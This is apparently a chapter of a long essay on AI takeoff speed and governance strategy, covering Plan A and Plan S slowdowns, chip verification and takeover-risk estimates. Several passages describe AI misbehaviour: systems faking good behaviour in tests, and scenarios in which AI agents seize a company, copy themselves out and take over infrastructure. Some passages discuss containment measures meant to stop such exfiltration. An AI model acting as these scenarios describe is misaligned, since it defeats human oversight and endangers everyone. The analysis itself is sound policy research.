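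Private notice gave the defenders a head start. The companies told the US government first and withheld their methods, so the warning reached the public without instructions for an attack. On 2 December the NSA, the US agency that makes and breaks codes, and two other federal offices said there was no "immediate and widespread threat" but urged industry to upgrade anyway. Eight large technology companies endorsed the guidance the same day. Anthropic and OpenAI have since moved their own switch from "several years out" to the first half of 2027, with critical systems finishing earlier. Much of the original wait must have been a matter of priorities, which gives some reason to hope that defence can speed up when it has to. But these are two rich software companies, and a regional hospital with twenty-year-old equipment can't do the same.

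The notice can't protect messages that someone has already copied. In an advisory quoted by Tsai (2026) in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, the NSA warns that adversaries are collecting encrypted data now to read later. Secrecy also makes defence harder, because a company that doesn't know which method is weak can't replace it first. Soghoian fears that people will upgrade in a panic, without the years of planning that went into fixing the Y2K date bug, and take systems down by changing them too fast. Two companies made their discoveries independently within a few months of each other, so a third with less interest in warning anyone may soon do the same.

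The defenders were also lucky that cryptographers had spent a decade worrying about a different threat and so had a replacement ready. In July the cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), thought the middle of a move to new methods was about the best time for AI to get good at codebreaking, unless it undermined all of the hard problems that cryptography relies on. If AI had found the same weaknesses in 2015, early notice would have helped much less, because there was no finished standard to switch to. A fast takeoff could put defenders back in that position, because models might break the replacements before anyone had finished installing them.

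### How a slow takeoff could still end badly

Countries may keep racing even when they have time to agree on rules. Two countries with equally good AI can still compete over how much they let it do, and the one that hands more of its factories and army to AI, with fewer people checking, may pull ahead. New inventions can also upset a balance that took years to reach. If each new generation of AI had a 2% chance of tipping the advantage decisively towards attack, the balance would have about a 55% chance of surviving thirty generations, which is well short of existential security.

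Part of the answer is that a slow takeoff gives close rivals less reason to be reckless. A company that falls three months behind loses some customers, whereas in a fast takeoff it might lose everything. This argument is weaker for governments, which have gone to war over smaller leads than three months of AI progress might bring. Defenders' AI also improves with each generation, so the 2% needn't stay constant. A lasting balance probably still needs limits on the most dangerous uses and a way to tighten them as capability grows, which would start to resemble a managed slowdown.

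*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, describes how humanity could also lose control without a takeover. Governments and markets serve people fairly well partly because they depend on people. A state that relies on workers' taxes, and on soldiers who might refuse to fire on a crowd, has to keep its citizens reasonably content. If AI does the work and the fighting, and the state lives off taxes on AI companies, that pressure disappears. Some governments that live off oil already do little to keep their citizens content.

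All of this can happen without anyone intending it. A firm replaces its staff because its competitors have, then lobbies for laws that suit firms without staff. People can still vote, but AI may write most of what they read before voting, and officials may rely on AI to learn what voters want. Losses in one area make losses in the others more likely. Competition drives the process, so it is a particular problem for a world of many powers. The gradual pace that helps elsewhere also makes each step look harmless.

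The obvious reply is that people would have years to notice they were losing influence, while they still had votes and property, and that honest AI advisers could help them see it coming. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring how much influence people still have and strengthening the ways they exercise it. A singleton wouldn't necessarily avoid the problem, since a single ruler with an AI workforce wouldn't need the public either. But a country that accepted slower growth to keep people in charge would need its rivals to do the same, so it would face the racing problem again.

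The risk of disempowerment could change the ranking of endgames even in a slow takeoff. In that scenario, the hypothetical planner from earlier sections preferred a multipolar world to a moratorium, but would prefer the moratorium if this risk lowered the value of a multipolar world from 0.7 to below 0.6.

Some people think a slow takeoff is harder for a well-meaning AI than a fast one. In a fast takeoff, the first aligned superintelligence has only humans to deal with and needs to prevent dangerous rivals just once. In a slow one, several superintelligences develop together, and at least some of them will probably have bad goals. The aligned ones then have to stay both safe and competitive for years, even though safety usually reduces performance.

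Christiano gave part of a reply in a 2019 essay, *The strategy-stealing assumption*. Whatever an unaligned AI does to gain influence, an aligned AI can usually copy on its owners' behalf, so people who start with most of the resources should keep most of them. How well this works depends on how much safety precautions slow the aligned systems' growth. Suppose aligned systems start with 90% of the world's AI resources, and the 10% held by unaligned systems doubles every year. If precautions limit the aligned systems' growth to 80% a year, they still have about 76% of the total after ten years. At 50% growth, they have about 34%. A slow takeoff makes the contest longer, but it also gives researchers more time to develop precautions that limit growth less.

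Christiano also listed ways the assumption could fail, one of which is that some strategies aren't worth copying. For example, an AI that doesn't care whether the biosphere survives can threaten to destroy it, but an AI that works for people can't credibly make the same threat. Even if a large majority of AI systems were aligned, they would be little help against this threat unless people had already installed defences good enough to prevent it from being carried out.

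## The case for choosing a slower takeoff

Takeoff speed depends partly on policy, but advocates of sole control and advocates of many powers both start with a forecast of it and pick an endgame to suit. An intelligence explosion, in which AI does the research that improves AI, would require enormous numbers of chips, and someone has to decide to use them for research instead of serving customers. Governments could limit how many chips exist or what companies do with them. On this view, anyone who fears a fast takeoff should try to prevent it.

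In *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* (2026), Thomas Larsen and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI progress, estimate that a tenfold cut in research computing power would make an intelligence explosion about six times slower. Their 80% confidence range is 3.5 to 8 times. The range is wide mostly because nobody is sure how fast AI software is improving now. If smaller cuts follow the same pattern, companies that reduced research from half of their computing power to a tenth would stretch a one-year takeoff to about three and a half years.

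### An off switch before a halt

Barnett and Scher, the MIRI researchers who listed seven things a national project has to get right, would prefer an international halt, reached in two stages. Governments would first build an "Off Switch" by locating the advanced chips, learning to tell whether a large data centre is training a new model, and giving some institution the legal power to shut it down. The halt would follow once enough governments wanted one. A government that doubts the danger can still agree to the first stage, because building the Off Switch doesn't commit it to a halt.

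Barnett and Scher compare this with three other paths. Under light-touch regulation, companies keep competing and governments mostly react, which could go well only if takeoff is slow enough for lawmakers to keep up. A US national project has to turn a short lead into lasting safety. Threats of sabotage might also hold AI back, but each government would have to guess what its rivals were building, and a wrong guess could start a war. A halt aims for similar restraint by agreement, with inspectors gathering much of the information that governments would otherwise need spies to get. It doesn't depend on how fast takeoff would be, as long as governments act before takeoff is under way.

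### Plan A, year by year

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, describes a managed slowdown as a story with dates. The group thinks most AI policies prove unworkable when someone tries to write a plausible account of them succeeding, so it tested its own proposal, Plan A, by writing one. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group doesn't think people can prevent superintelligence (AI far better than the best humans at everything), only delay it until the world is ready.

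According to AI Futures Project's announcement, superintelligence in the story would arrive in 2030 by default, and the deal delays it to 2040. *What Is AI 2040?*, a summary by Hamamoto (2026), says that if the companies race instead, AI takes over coding in early 2030 and superintelligence follows about a year later.

The United States proposes the deal in 2029 and China accepts. Companies that have bought more than about $100 million worth of AI chips declare them first, then chip factories declare their sales, and each country sends inspectors to the other's data centres. All new training stops for around six months while engineers install monitoring equipment, but existing models stay available to customers. By the end of the year, each government is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1% of AI computing power, and most other countries have joined.

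Research restarts in 2030 under new rules. Companies publish almost everything about how they train their models, while customers' conversations stay private. Regulators slow development whenever they aren't confident about safety. With the algorithms public and no company racing ahead, dozens of companies in many countries catch up with the leaders. The rules also steer companies towards bigger training runs and away from new algorithms, because nobody can take back a published idea the way a government can switch off a data centre.

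In 2035 AI matches the top human experts in every field, and the countries pause there. The authors hope AI at this level is strong enough to transform the economy and do alignment research but weak enough for people to contain. In *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander (2026), who helped write parts of the story, imagines data centres with connections so slow that copying a model out would take decades, and AIs from rival companies and countries watching each other for anything suspicious. Meanwhile, billions of AI copies work on alignment. If they succeed, regulators allow a careful move to superintelligence in 2040; otherwise, the pause continues.

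*Comparing Possible Plans*, a supplement by Eli Lifland, estimates how long takeoff would last, from AI that automates coding to AI capable of seizing control. Hamamoto reports that Lifland's median is about six years under Plan A, two or three years if the United States sabotages Chinese projects to buy time, and one year if the companies race. Lifland gives Plan A a 72% chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI, compared with 50% for sabotage and 25% for racing.

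These figures are guesses by Lifland, who co-wrote Plan A and is "very much not confident" in the exact numbers. They also combine the effect of slower progress with the effect of more safety work. Lifland assumes safety researchers put in about a million years of work under Plan A and 200 in a race, so six years of slow progress with today's safety teams would presumably help much less than Plan A.

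"Slow" is relative here too. In the story, real US output grows by about 50% in 2032, and governments later agree to cap growth at one doubling a year. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the group, told Semafor, "We're not exactly de-growthers." Another supplement, *Plan A Assumptions*, separates the group's recommendations from its predictions. The group recommends the slower pace and predicts that the growth would happen even at that pace.

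### Making room for many powers

A multipolar endgame needs time to study weaker systems, rivals close enough to check one another, and some way to stop a country that tries to break away. The earlier argument for many powers relied on the hope that a slow takeoff would provide these conditions, whereas Plan A is meant to secure them by agreement.

In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo says that without an intelligence explosion, a six-month lead over rivals is only a commercial advantage. He adds that publishing the research reduces even that advantage and makes it harder for a company or a president to train secret loyalties into a model that millions of people use.

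The plan for stopping a country that breaks away from the deal is "mutually assured compute destruction", in which the United States could destroy the data centres that China built under the deal, and China could destroy the American ones. Chips might need a regular code from the rival government to keep working. The countries might also build new data centres where the rival's army could reach them first, with China's in Canada and America's in Mongolia. An owner about to lose a data centre would wreck the chips so that the rival couldn't use them. Kokotajlo wants this destruction to be too expensive for anyone to use over a tariff, but with so little bloodshed that it doesn't start a world war.

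This is deterrence by sabotage, but with a faster response and more time to act. In the earlier made-up example, a government needed about three months to respond to a breakthrough and might have had only one month. Under Plan A, live research logs might cut detection to a week, and a kill switch might cut the sabotage to a day. Even if the decision still takes two weeks, the whole response would take about three weeks. A slower takeoff would also give the government more than a month to respond.

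The weak point is now the decision to destroy a rival's chips. Tom Davidson has pointed out that a country facing nuclear attack expects to be destroyed anyway, so its threat to retaliate is believable. By contrast, a country that destroys its rival's chips loses its own in return, and the more its economy depends on AI, the more it will hesitate. Kokotajlo accepts that governments might back down if a rival's safety case looked fairly good but was wrong. He told 80,000 Hours that his biggest worry is regulators approving something dangerous.

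It is also unclear whether Plan A ends with many powers. In Alexander's account, once people are very sure that AIs are aligned, they give them the final say over things like nuclear weapons, while human governments keep making policy. By then people could no longer shut the AIs down. If AIs from different countries jointly enforced the rules, the result would look a lot like one of Bostrom's gentler singletons. Under Plan A, people would keep their options open for a decade, then give up many of them for security.

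### Hidden projects

Neither government trusts the other, so the deal has to work even if both cheat. AI Futures Project imagined a Chinese project using smuggled chips under a hydroelectric power station. Alexander says inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips, and reports the group's estimate that a project using the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

Larsen's estimate shows why takeoff speed matters. Suppose a covert project has a hundredth of the computing power that a leading company would have used in an open race. If each tenfold cut makes progress six times slower, the project is 36 times slower. A takeoff that would have lasted a year would then take 36 years, but one that would have lasted a month would take only three years. Both figures are probably too high, because the covert project can read everyone else's published research, and 1.5% of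 the world's chips is more than a hundredth of what any single company owns.

Kokotajlo concludes from this more generally that people who think a small secret project could reach superintelligence in two years should expect the big open projects to get there in months if nobody restrains them. A faster takeoff makes a slowdown harder to enforce, but it also makes the outcome without one worse.

The calculation also assumes that progress depends mainly on computing power. One reader of *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* asked what would happen if a covert project rushed to build a brain-like design. The reply was that sudden leaps using far less computing power than the leaders use have been rare. This is reasonable if takeoff is continuous, but a discontinuous takeoff would be such a leap. Plan A discourages companies from looking for new algorithms, but anyone who publishes one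 also gives it to the covert projects.

### Plan S, and what happens when a pause ends

The same group sketches an alternative called Plan S, short for "shut it all down", in which governments halt all progress at the frontier for at least a few years. Larsen lists several conditions that different versions might set for resuming development, including progress in alignment, reliable lie detectors for AI, or humans with enhanced intelligence.

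In the group's story, as Hamamoto recounts it, existing models stay in use but governments ban research into better algorithms. By the end of 2030, the agreement covers 99% of AI computing power and every advanced chip factory. Secret projects appear in many places, but computer scientists come to regard AI research much the way biologists regard human cloning, and progress slows to a tenth of its earlier speed or less.

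Plan A is sympathetic to halting earlier and says this might be better than its own proposal. An earlier halt is simpler, so regulators have fewer chances to make a mistake. Under Plan A, they must repeatedly judge whether the next system is safe while companies press them to approve it. Plan A also holds AI just below the level where it could escape control. If takeoff from that level would be sudden, one bad approval could be fatal, and an earlier halt leaves more room for error.

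Their main objection is that a halt won't last. Alexander points out that strategic arms treaties between Washington and Moscow lasted for decades before the last one expired in 2026, but the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. Chips and algorithms also keep improving, until someone can train a dangerous AI on hardware that a university could afford and inspectors could easily miss. If the deal breaks down after three years, researchers under Plan A will have spent that time working with increasingly capable AI assistants, while those under Plan S will have had much less help.

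Lifland estimates a roughly 35–40% chance that a slowdown deal dissolves or becomes badly impaired within five years. This also counts against Plan A, which needs a deal to last a decade. If the yearly risk stayed the same, the chance of a deal lasting that long would be only about 36–42%. Lifland thinks better AI would help to stabilise the deal, for instance by improving inspection, but isn't confident of that.

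How a pause ends matters as much as how long it lasts. Under Plan A, chips pile up while the deal holds, creating a "hardware overhang". In Kokotajlo's example, the world is a year from superintelligence in 2029, but if the deal collapses in 2033, the extra chips mean it is perhaps only a month away. That is why the plan is to destroy them. Davidson would rather restrict new chips and let software improve, since rebuilding the chip supply after a collapse would take time. Kokotajlo thinks this is a reasonable alternative, but notes that algorithmic progress can't be undone.

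Countries can also waste a pause. In one of the group's war games, they sharply restricted computing power without requiring any openness about research. After a couple of years, they had learned little about alignment. Then a new administration lifted the restrictions, and misaligned AI took over. Kokotajlo recalls something like this happening about twice.

In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Mowshowitz replies to critics who want something slower than Plan A that slower would be better if it were achievable. But nobody knows whether Plan A or a slower plan is more achievable. A commenter on *What's the plan for Plan A legislation* thought political momentum was building towards Plan S. A ban on training new models is much easier to explain to voters than ten years of judging safety cases. The choice mostly depends on whether agreements between rivals are more likely to break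 down than regulators are to make mistakes.

### Acting before the evidence arrives

A fast takeoff makes a halt most necessary and leaves the least time to agree on one. In the racing version of *AI 2040*, about a year passes between AI that automates coding and superintelligence. Alexander expects the equipment for monitoring data centres to take one or two years to get ready, so a government that waited for AI to automate coding before ordering it would probably get it too late. In a slow takeoff, governments have more time, but each warning is milder and the case for giving up profits looks weaker.

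Kokotajlo's group has run about 100 war games, and they show the same problem. The United States and China fairly often agree to unplug their data centres, but usually after an AI has gone rogue, when it no longer helps. In one game, AIs at several companies warned that they couldn't safely align their successors and recommended a pause, but the players acting as chief executives told them to go faster. The agreements come late partly because of how the organisers set up the games, most of which start only a few months before AI automates AI research. About ten games began with both countries already interested in something like Plan A, and on average those went much better.

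This is a good reason to build an off switch early, as MIRI proposes. It is also awkward for Plan A's own schedule. Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of AI research is the end of 2028, so on his forecast there is about an even chance that takeoff has begun before the story's deal in 2029. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from the same group, moved its forecasts slightly earlier still.

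Kokotajlo now wishes the story had begun with American regulation. The United States could start without waiting for a treaty, and China would find an offer more believable from a country that had already restrained its own companies. He also argues that slowing American AI would slow Chinese AI, because Chinese developers copy so much from American ones. In August the group suggested several rules that a government could adopt alone. One would let companies automate AI research only with models that had finished training at least nine months earlier. That would weaken the feedback loop behind a fast takeoff without stopping companies from selling new models.

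People inside the companies have begun to publicly support slowing down. Hamamoto reports that in late July 2026 more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to back an international effort to pace automated AI development. On 12 September Amodei published an essay titled *We Must Pace the Frontier*. On 30 September Kokotajlo urged a Senate subcommittee to redirect chips away from automating AI research, and suggested that the leading companies cut the share of their computing power used for this from around half to something like 10%.

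An essay and an open letter don't bind anyone, and a company that slows down alone may lose its place to a competitor. Anthropic and OpenAI were still testing unreleased models in the months before December, when they announced what those models had found in cryptography. The public support matters mainly because it weakens one argument against regulation, since lawmakers can no longer assume that the whole industry wants to go as fast as possible.

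### Would China and the United States agree?

Many critics think a verified deal between the US and China is implausible. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that inspection doesn't solve the bargaining problem. China would want access to algorithms and time to catch up, which are the concessions the US is least likely to make. China would see a deal that preserved a decisive American lead as containment. The Baruch Plan failed for a similar reason.

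Plan A avoids the Baruch Plan's main problem, because neither country has to submit to a majority. Each regulates its own companies, and each can destroy the other's new data centres. The United States also keeps more computing power than China throughout. But none of these terms is a reason for the United States to give up its lead in algorithms. Kokotajlo argues that the lead may not be worth having, because the winner of the race could lose control of the AI or provoke a war, or a president or chief executive could use the AI to become a dictator. He thinks the United States is probably less likely than China to want a deal, since leaders tend to believe things are going well.

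China has its own reasons to refuse. Kokotajlo suspects that its leaders think time is on their side and don't take loss of control very seriously. They might change their minds after a serious accident, or if they realised that a shortage of chips would keep them behind when it mattered most. Even then, smuggling could ruin a deal, because Beijing can't prove that it isn't hiding smuggled chips if it can't find all of those in its territory.

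The group accepts that its plan is unlikely to happen. It puts the chance at 3–15% in the comparison Hamamoto summarises, while 80,000 Hours gives 5–20%. But the group argues that political limits can change quickly. The United States and the Soviet Union became allies within months of Hitler's invasion, and the Trump administration went from opposing AI regulation to using export controls to stop the deployment of an Anthropic model.

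Trying to slow takeoff can be worthwhile even when the odds of success are low. For the made-up planner of earlier sections, the best option was worth 0.42 in a slow takeoff and 0.18 in a fast one. If a failed attempt wouldn't lower the value of a fast takeoff, the planner should try at any odds. If failure uses up preparation time and lowers that value to 0.16, the attempt needs about an 8% chance of success. If failure lowers it to 0.12, the attempt needs 20%. The authors' estimates of how likely Plan A is to happen at all fall on both sides of 8%, but its chance given a determined effort should be higher.

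### If self-improvement stalls

Plan A says little about a world in which AI never speeds up AI research very much. A slowdown in that world would delay cures and cheaper goods to prevent an intelligence explosion that wasn't coming. Alexander concedes that he is "wrong about everything" if AI is heading only for some impressive inventions in the 2040s.

Some of the downsides would be small. A ceiling on capability doesn't restrict anyone if nobody can build a system that reaches it, and 80,000 Hours estimates that verification hardware would add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre. Openness about training would be useful even without a takeoff, since companies could build hidden biases into ordinary chatbots and people could gradually lose influence.

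Other drawbacks would be larger. Companies that have to publish their discoveries have less reason to fund them, and Plan A deliberately discourages new algorithms. If progress then slowed, nobody could easily tell whether AI had hit a natural limit or the rules had stopped people from finding a way past it. Governments would also have gained a lot of power over data centres and might not want to give it back. An off switch suits this world better because governments can build one and never use it.

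## How timelines and alignment difficulty reorder the strategies

Two planners can agree on how fast AI will improve and still want different endgames because they disagree about how hard alignment is, meaning how hard it is to make an AI reliably pursue what people want it to. Amodei and the AI Futures Project are nearly an example. Both expect very powerful AI within a few years, and both want companies to slow down. Amodei published a second essay on pacing the frontier on 30 November 2026, and Lifland (2026) replied the next day in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*.

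In an essay, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable" and wrote that it is possible to build AI safely. Lifland takes the essay to mean that a slowdown within the United States could make the risk very small. The AI Futures Project doesn't think anyone is within a year or two of knowing how to align a superintelligence with high confidence. It expects the work to need many years of slowdown, much longer than America's lead over China, so China has to slow down too. The group would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate. It would resume research only if China seemed determined to race regardless.

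Suppose the leader is *L* years ahead and alignment needs *N* extra years of work. The leader can afford to do that work alone only if

*N* < *L*.

Two people could agree on every date and growth rate and still need different strategies because they disagree about how long alignment will take. With a one-year lead, someone who thinks it needs six more months can settle for a domestic slowdown, but someone who thinks it needs ten more years needs a treaty. Amodei seems to accept that strategy depends on alignment difficulty, since the essay adds that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed safe AI was possible.

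### A grid of three strategies

A 2024 analysis of global AI governance strategies mapped this kind of disagreement. It compared cooperative development, a global moratorium and "strategic advantage", in which the United States or a group of allies races ahead through a national project. One axis of its grid is the time until AI can fully replace a remote worker at any economically or scientifically relevant task. The other is alignment difficulty. At the easy end, today's methods keep working all the way to superintelligence. At the impossible end, any deep-learning system starts seeking power once it is superhuman, whatever its makers do. In simplified form, the preferred strategies are:

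| Time until such AI | Easy alignment | Moderate | Very hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 20 years | Cooperative development | Cooperative development | Cooperative development |
| 5 to 20 years | Cooperative development | Cooperative development with stronger rules, or strategic advantage | Moratorium |
| Roughly 3 to 5 years | Strategic advantage | Strategic advantage or moratorium | Moratorium |
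| 3 years or less | Moratorium, tentatively | Moratorium | Moratorium |

If timelines are longer than twenty years, cooperation is the best strategy however hard alignment is. Regulators have time to learn, and researchers might solve even a very hard problem. Cooperation also creates the fewest dangers of its own, because it doesn't put one project in charge of everything or give up the benefits of AI, and governments can still switch to something stricter later. Racing is a particularly bad idea this early because it speeds up AI and worsens relations between countries without bringing a decisive lead any closer.

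If the timeline shrinks to a few years and alignment is easy, strategic advantage becomes the top-ranked strategy. Rivals have more reason to break shared rules, and attackers can use new technology before most of society has installed the defences. The winner can trust its own AI, so the main question is who gets it first, and a strong, accountable state could keep it away from terrorists. Racing also gives up less time, because only a few years were left anyway.

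Harder alignment weakens that case. At moderate difficulty, an AI may learn to fake good behaviour during tests, so a regulator who relies on ordinary testing will approve systems that shouldn't pass. Researchers could develop better tests in ten or fifteen years, but with only three or four, a government has to choose between trusting its project and supporting a halt. When alignment is very hard, the analysts call the competition a "suicide race", because nobody can control the AI and it no longer matters who builds it.

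In a fast takeoff, the made-up planner from earlier sections valued aiming for a moratorium at 0.18 and a single controlling power, once reached, at 0.6. Suppose a national project's bid for control has a 60% chance of succeeding without a war or a coup, and let *a* be the chance that its AI is aligned. The bid is then worth 0.6 × 0.6 × *a*, or 0.36*a*, which beats the moratorium only if *a* is above 50%. If *a* is close to zero, improving the project's security or its lead adds little to the bid's value.

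In the bottom row, a moratorium is recommended even when alignment is easy, but for a different reason. Even if every AI followed instructions, terrorists would get new weapons, workers would lose their jobs and rival states would panic before anyone had prepared, and a halt would give people time to deal with these problems. This row is the least convincing. The analysts rule out cooperative development on very short timelines because countries would have too much reason to race or cheat. A moratorium requires countries to give up even more, so it ought to fail for the same reason.

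### What the ranking takes for granted

The analysts can recommend a moratorium there because they assume all three strategies are feasible in principle. They estimate that cooperative development is the easiest to get governments to adopt and a moratorium the hardest, but they leave these differences out of the grid. They also assume that good-faith talks with China are possible, that a strong enough warning could get countries to slow down together, and that laws could make companies test their systems properly.

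The grid assumes a reader who starts out roughly indifferent between the strategies, which the analysts admit is unrealistic. It is therefore better for working out which way to shift your view than for choosing a strategy. For example, someone who expects a national project to start a world war should oppose one somewhat less if alignment turns out to be easy and time is short, but still shouldn't support it.

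The rankings record the analysts' judgement and are not based on a model or data. Strategic advantage falls between the other two strategies, gaining on cooperation as alignment gets harder and on a moratorium as it gets easier. The analysts can therefore be right both when they write that it gains from easier alignment and when they write that it gains from harder alignment, though the two claims seem to conflict. Still, the exact borders between cells are not very reliable.

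The milestone a timeline refers to also matters. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists several events that people might mean when they give a timeline, including the moment AI takes over AI research and people are no longer involved, and the point of no return, after which human decisions can't change the outcome. A strategy has to work before the point of no return, which might come well before or well after AI can do every remote job.

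Anyone acting on the bottom row has to consider feasibility. In *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, Jurkovic (2026) estimates a median date of perhaps early 2028 for superintelligence without a slowdown, and thinks avoiding catastrophe may well require a pause or an aggressive slowdown within 6–12 months. A treaty would take too long, so Jurkovic recommends persuading the leading companies to slow down without waiting for any government, lobbying California, and turning to Washington only if a serious incident makes federal action likely. The shorter timeline changes both the preferred strategy and who could carry it out. A few companies can agree on something in six months, but they can't bind the rest of the world to it.

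### Whether a longer wait means a slower takeoff

The grid has no axis for takeoff speed, which the analysts treat as mostly determined by the timeline. They reason that because AI is already quite capable, a long wait for the next milestone implies gradual progress towards it.

A longer timeline means a slower average pace, but the average is weak evidence about the speed of takeoff, which happens near the end. If AI takes 30 years to make the progress it might have made in three, its average pace is a tenth as fast. It could still stall for 28 of those years and make most of the progress in the last two.

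If AI arrives late, the likely speed of takeoff depends on the reason for the delay. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, AIs doing research will run into the same difficulty as human researchers, and takeoff will probably be slow. If AI is missing one important idea, progress could be abrupt once somebody has it, especially after thirty more years of chip-making. If governments have been holding AI back, takeoff could go either way, depending on what accumulated during the delay. The analysts' rule that long timelines go with slow takeoff is therefore a fair default only for the first kind of delay and a poor guide otherwise, so it's worth considering timelines and takeoff speed separately.

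### The four combinations

A long timeline with a slow takeoff gives people the most time at every stage. Cooperative development suits it best, and almost anyone worried about safety would choose this combination if they could. The drawbacks are that cures and cheaper goods would arrive decades later, and that people might lose influence too gradually to notice.

A long timeline with a fast takeoff gives people decades to prepare for something they can't study yet. Inspectors and an off switch could be ready in time, but safety researchers might spend those decades on the wrong kind of system. By the time a breakthrough came, many more countries would probably own enough chips to use it, so a single project would have more trouble keeping it to itself. The grid's advice to cooperate on long timelines is weakest here, because rules written for gradual progress may fail during a sudden jump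 in capabilities.

If the timeline is short and takeoff is slow, most of the preparation has to happen during takeoff, while people can see what they are dealing with. If takeoff is fast instead, only plans that already exist are of much use. A halt looks best in that case mainly because it might turn the situation into one of the other three combinations of timeline and takeoff speed.

Hardware overhang causes trouble here. Chips pile up whenever something other than hardware holds AI back, such as a missing idea or a ban on large training runs, and developers can use them all at once when the obstacle is gone.

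Suppose, as a made-up example, that the world's AI computing power doubles every year during a four-year ban on AI research, so that it ends up 16 times as large. Larsen estimated that a tenfold cut in research computing power would make an intelligence explosion about six times slower. If the same relationship holds for increases, 16 times as much computing power would make it nearly nine times faster, and a takeoff that would have lasted a year would last about six weeks. Kokotajlo guesses that a four-year delay would shorten takeoff slightly more, from a year to perhaps a month. The ban would therefore lengthen a short timeline but turn a moderate takeoff into a very fast one.

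A short pause compresses takeoff less. Under the same assumptions, a one-year pause doubles the number of chips and cuts a twelve-month takeoff to about seven months. The world gains a year before takeoff but loses five months during it. This is a net loss only if a month during takeoff is worth more than about 2.4 months beforehand, which is possible because researchers would have much more dangerous systems to learn from during takeoff.

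The problem also shrinks if countries limit chips as well as training. Advanced chips come from a few factories that depend on suppliers in several countries, so production may be easier to restrain than research. And a ban on large training runs would remove one of the main reasons to buy chips.

### The case for going early

OpenAI has long been associated with the view that a short timeline and a slow takeoff are the safest combination. Two LessWrong writers tried to make the strongest case for this view, without fully accepting it. In their version, the world gives up some time before takeoff in return for more time during it. Time during takeoff is more useful because researchers, lawmakers and the public can respond to systems that already exist.

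There were several reasons to expect an early start to produce a slower takeoff. Only a handful of companies were at the frontier at the time, all of them Western, and most took the danger seriously enough to fund safety work, so they might have been able to agree to slow down when it mattered. Training took so much computing power that nobody could do it in secret, and there were fewer spare chips than there would be later. A leading company that believed all this might reasonably use up whatever overhang it found, even if that brought powerful AI sooner. It might also release systems it could have held back, because otherwise a competitor would release something similar later and the public would face a bigger jump.

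One objection was that companies can't just choose a slow takeoff, because takeoff speed depends mostly on the technology. The reader who raised it roughly estimated humanity's chance of survival in two equally likely worlds. In the first, takeoff is fast whatever anyone does and alignment is hard, so the chance is 1% if companies hold back and 0% if they speed up. In the second, overhang matters and alignment is merely tricky, and the chance is 5% if they hold back and 50% if they speed up. On average, speeding up gives 25% and holding back gives 3%. The result depends on the assumed probabilities. If holding back instead gives a 20% chance in the first world and 40% in the second, it has the better average, 30% to 25%.

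Only part of the argument has held up. It relied heavily on a pact among a few Western companies, but by 2026 almost every serious plan for slowing down AI had to account for China.

In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have*, wolajacy (2026) argues that progress depends on investment in the short run and Moore's law (the steady improvement of chips) in the long run, and that it looks exponential only because spending has grown so quickly. If so, a company can't permanently use up the overhang of spare chips. Each impressive model attracts money, which pays for more data centres, so the next stock of chips arrives sooner than it would have. Going faster certainly shortens the timeline, but it slows takeoff only if takeoff begins before the new chips arrive.

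Heavy investment means companies leave few chips idle. Kokotajlo told the Senate that the leading companies put around half of their computing power into automating AI research. Even if they abandoned all their customers, they could only double that, which by Larsen's estimate would speed up an intelligence explosion about 1.7 times. Altman was worried about a much larger jump, so going early may have worked in this narrow sense. But an intelligence explosion only requires AI that can find better algorithms for the chips already in use, and going early did nothing to prevent that.

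wolajacy uses the same premise to argue against pausing. Investors are easily frightened, so a pause would probably end the boom, leave AI to creep forward with Moore's law, and perhaps mean that nobody ever builds superintelligence, which the post considers worse than a moderate risk of extinction. This undercuts the overhang argument, because if the money leaves, far fewer new chips pile up. A planner who fears a fast takeoff might see a long slump as the best outcome on offer. The chips already in data centres would still be there, though, and so would the published research.

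### Christiano in November 2026

Paul Christiano's 2018 essay did more than any other to make gradual takeoff a respectable forecast, and the 2024 analysis listed him among the supporters of cooperative development. Patel interviewed him in *Paul Christiano* (2026) shortly after he joined OpenAI's board, though he spoke as a private citizen. Christiano now gives "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down. By superintelligence he means AI that could overthrow a government and is so much better than people at almost everything that they would have little hope of controlling it. He puts the risk of an AI takeover in the next year nearer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly higher if companies go at full speed. According to EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50% if Labs Fail* (2026), he puts the risk near 50% over three years if the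 companies take no proactive steps.

If only a superintelligence could take over, a 10% chance of takeover and at most a one-in-three chance of superintelligence imply at least a 30% chance that a superintelligence built in the next year would take over. According to Patel, Christiano doesn't think any single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence. The hope is that AI systems will work out how to control it during the intelligence explosion.

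Häggström (2026), in *Timelines are getting crazy short*, summarises how Christiano thinks things could go wrong. In this scenario, a group of AI agents inside a company gains control of the company and copies itself out. Billions of copies then take over the internet's infrastructure and later the US government.

Christiano wants developers to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect them from theft. He says this is because "extremely unsophisticated actors" recently got into both OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems, with enough access to take most of their algorithmic work (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). He thinks fixing this would take at least several months, and possibly 6–12. He admits that few people share his view, but thinks a pause would be reasonably likely if everyone at the two companies agreed on it.

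The obvious change is the date. Constantin reports that Christiano pointed to hundreds of mathematical results that the two companies' systems produced in about a month, and to a finding about Anthropic by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. In the longer extracts in Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano's main short-term worry is that AI is taking over the work of developing AI. Mowshowitz thinks Christiano might have described much the same world in 2016, except for the timing.

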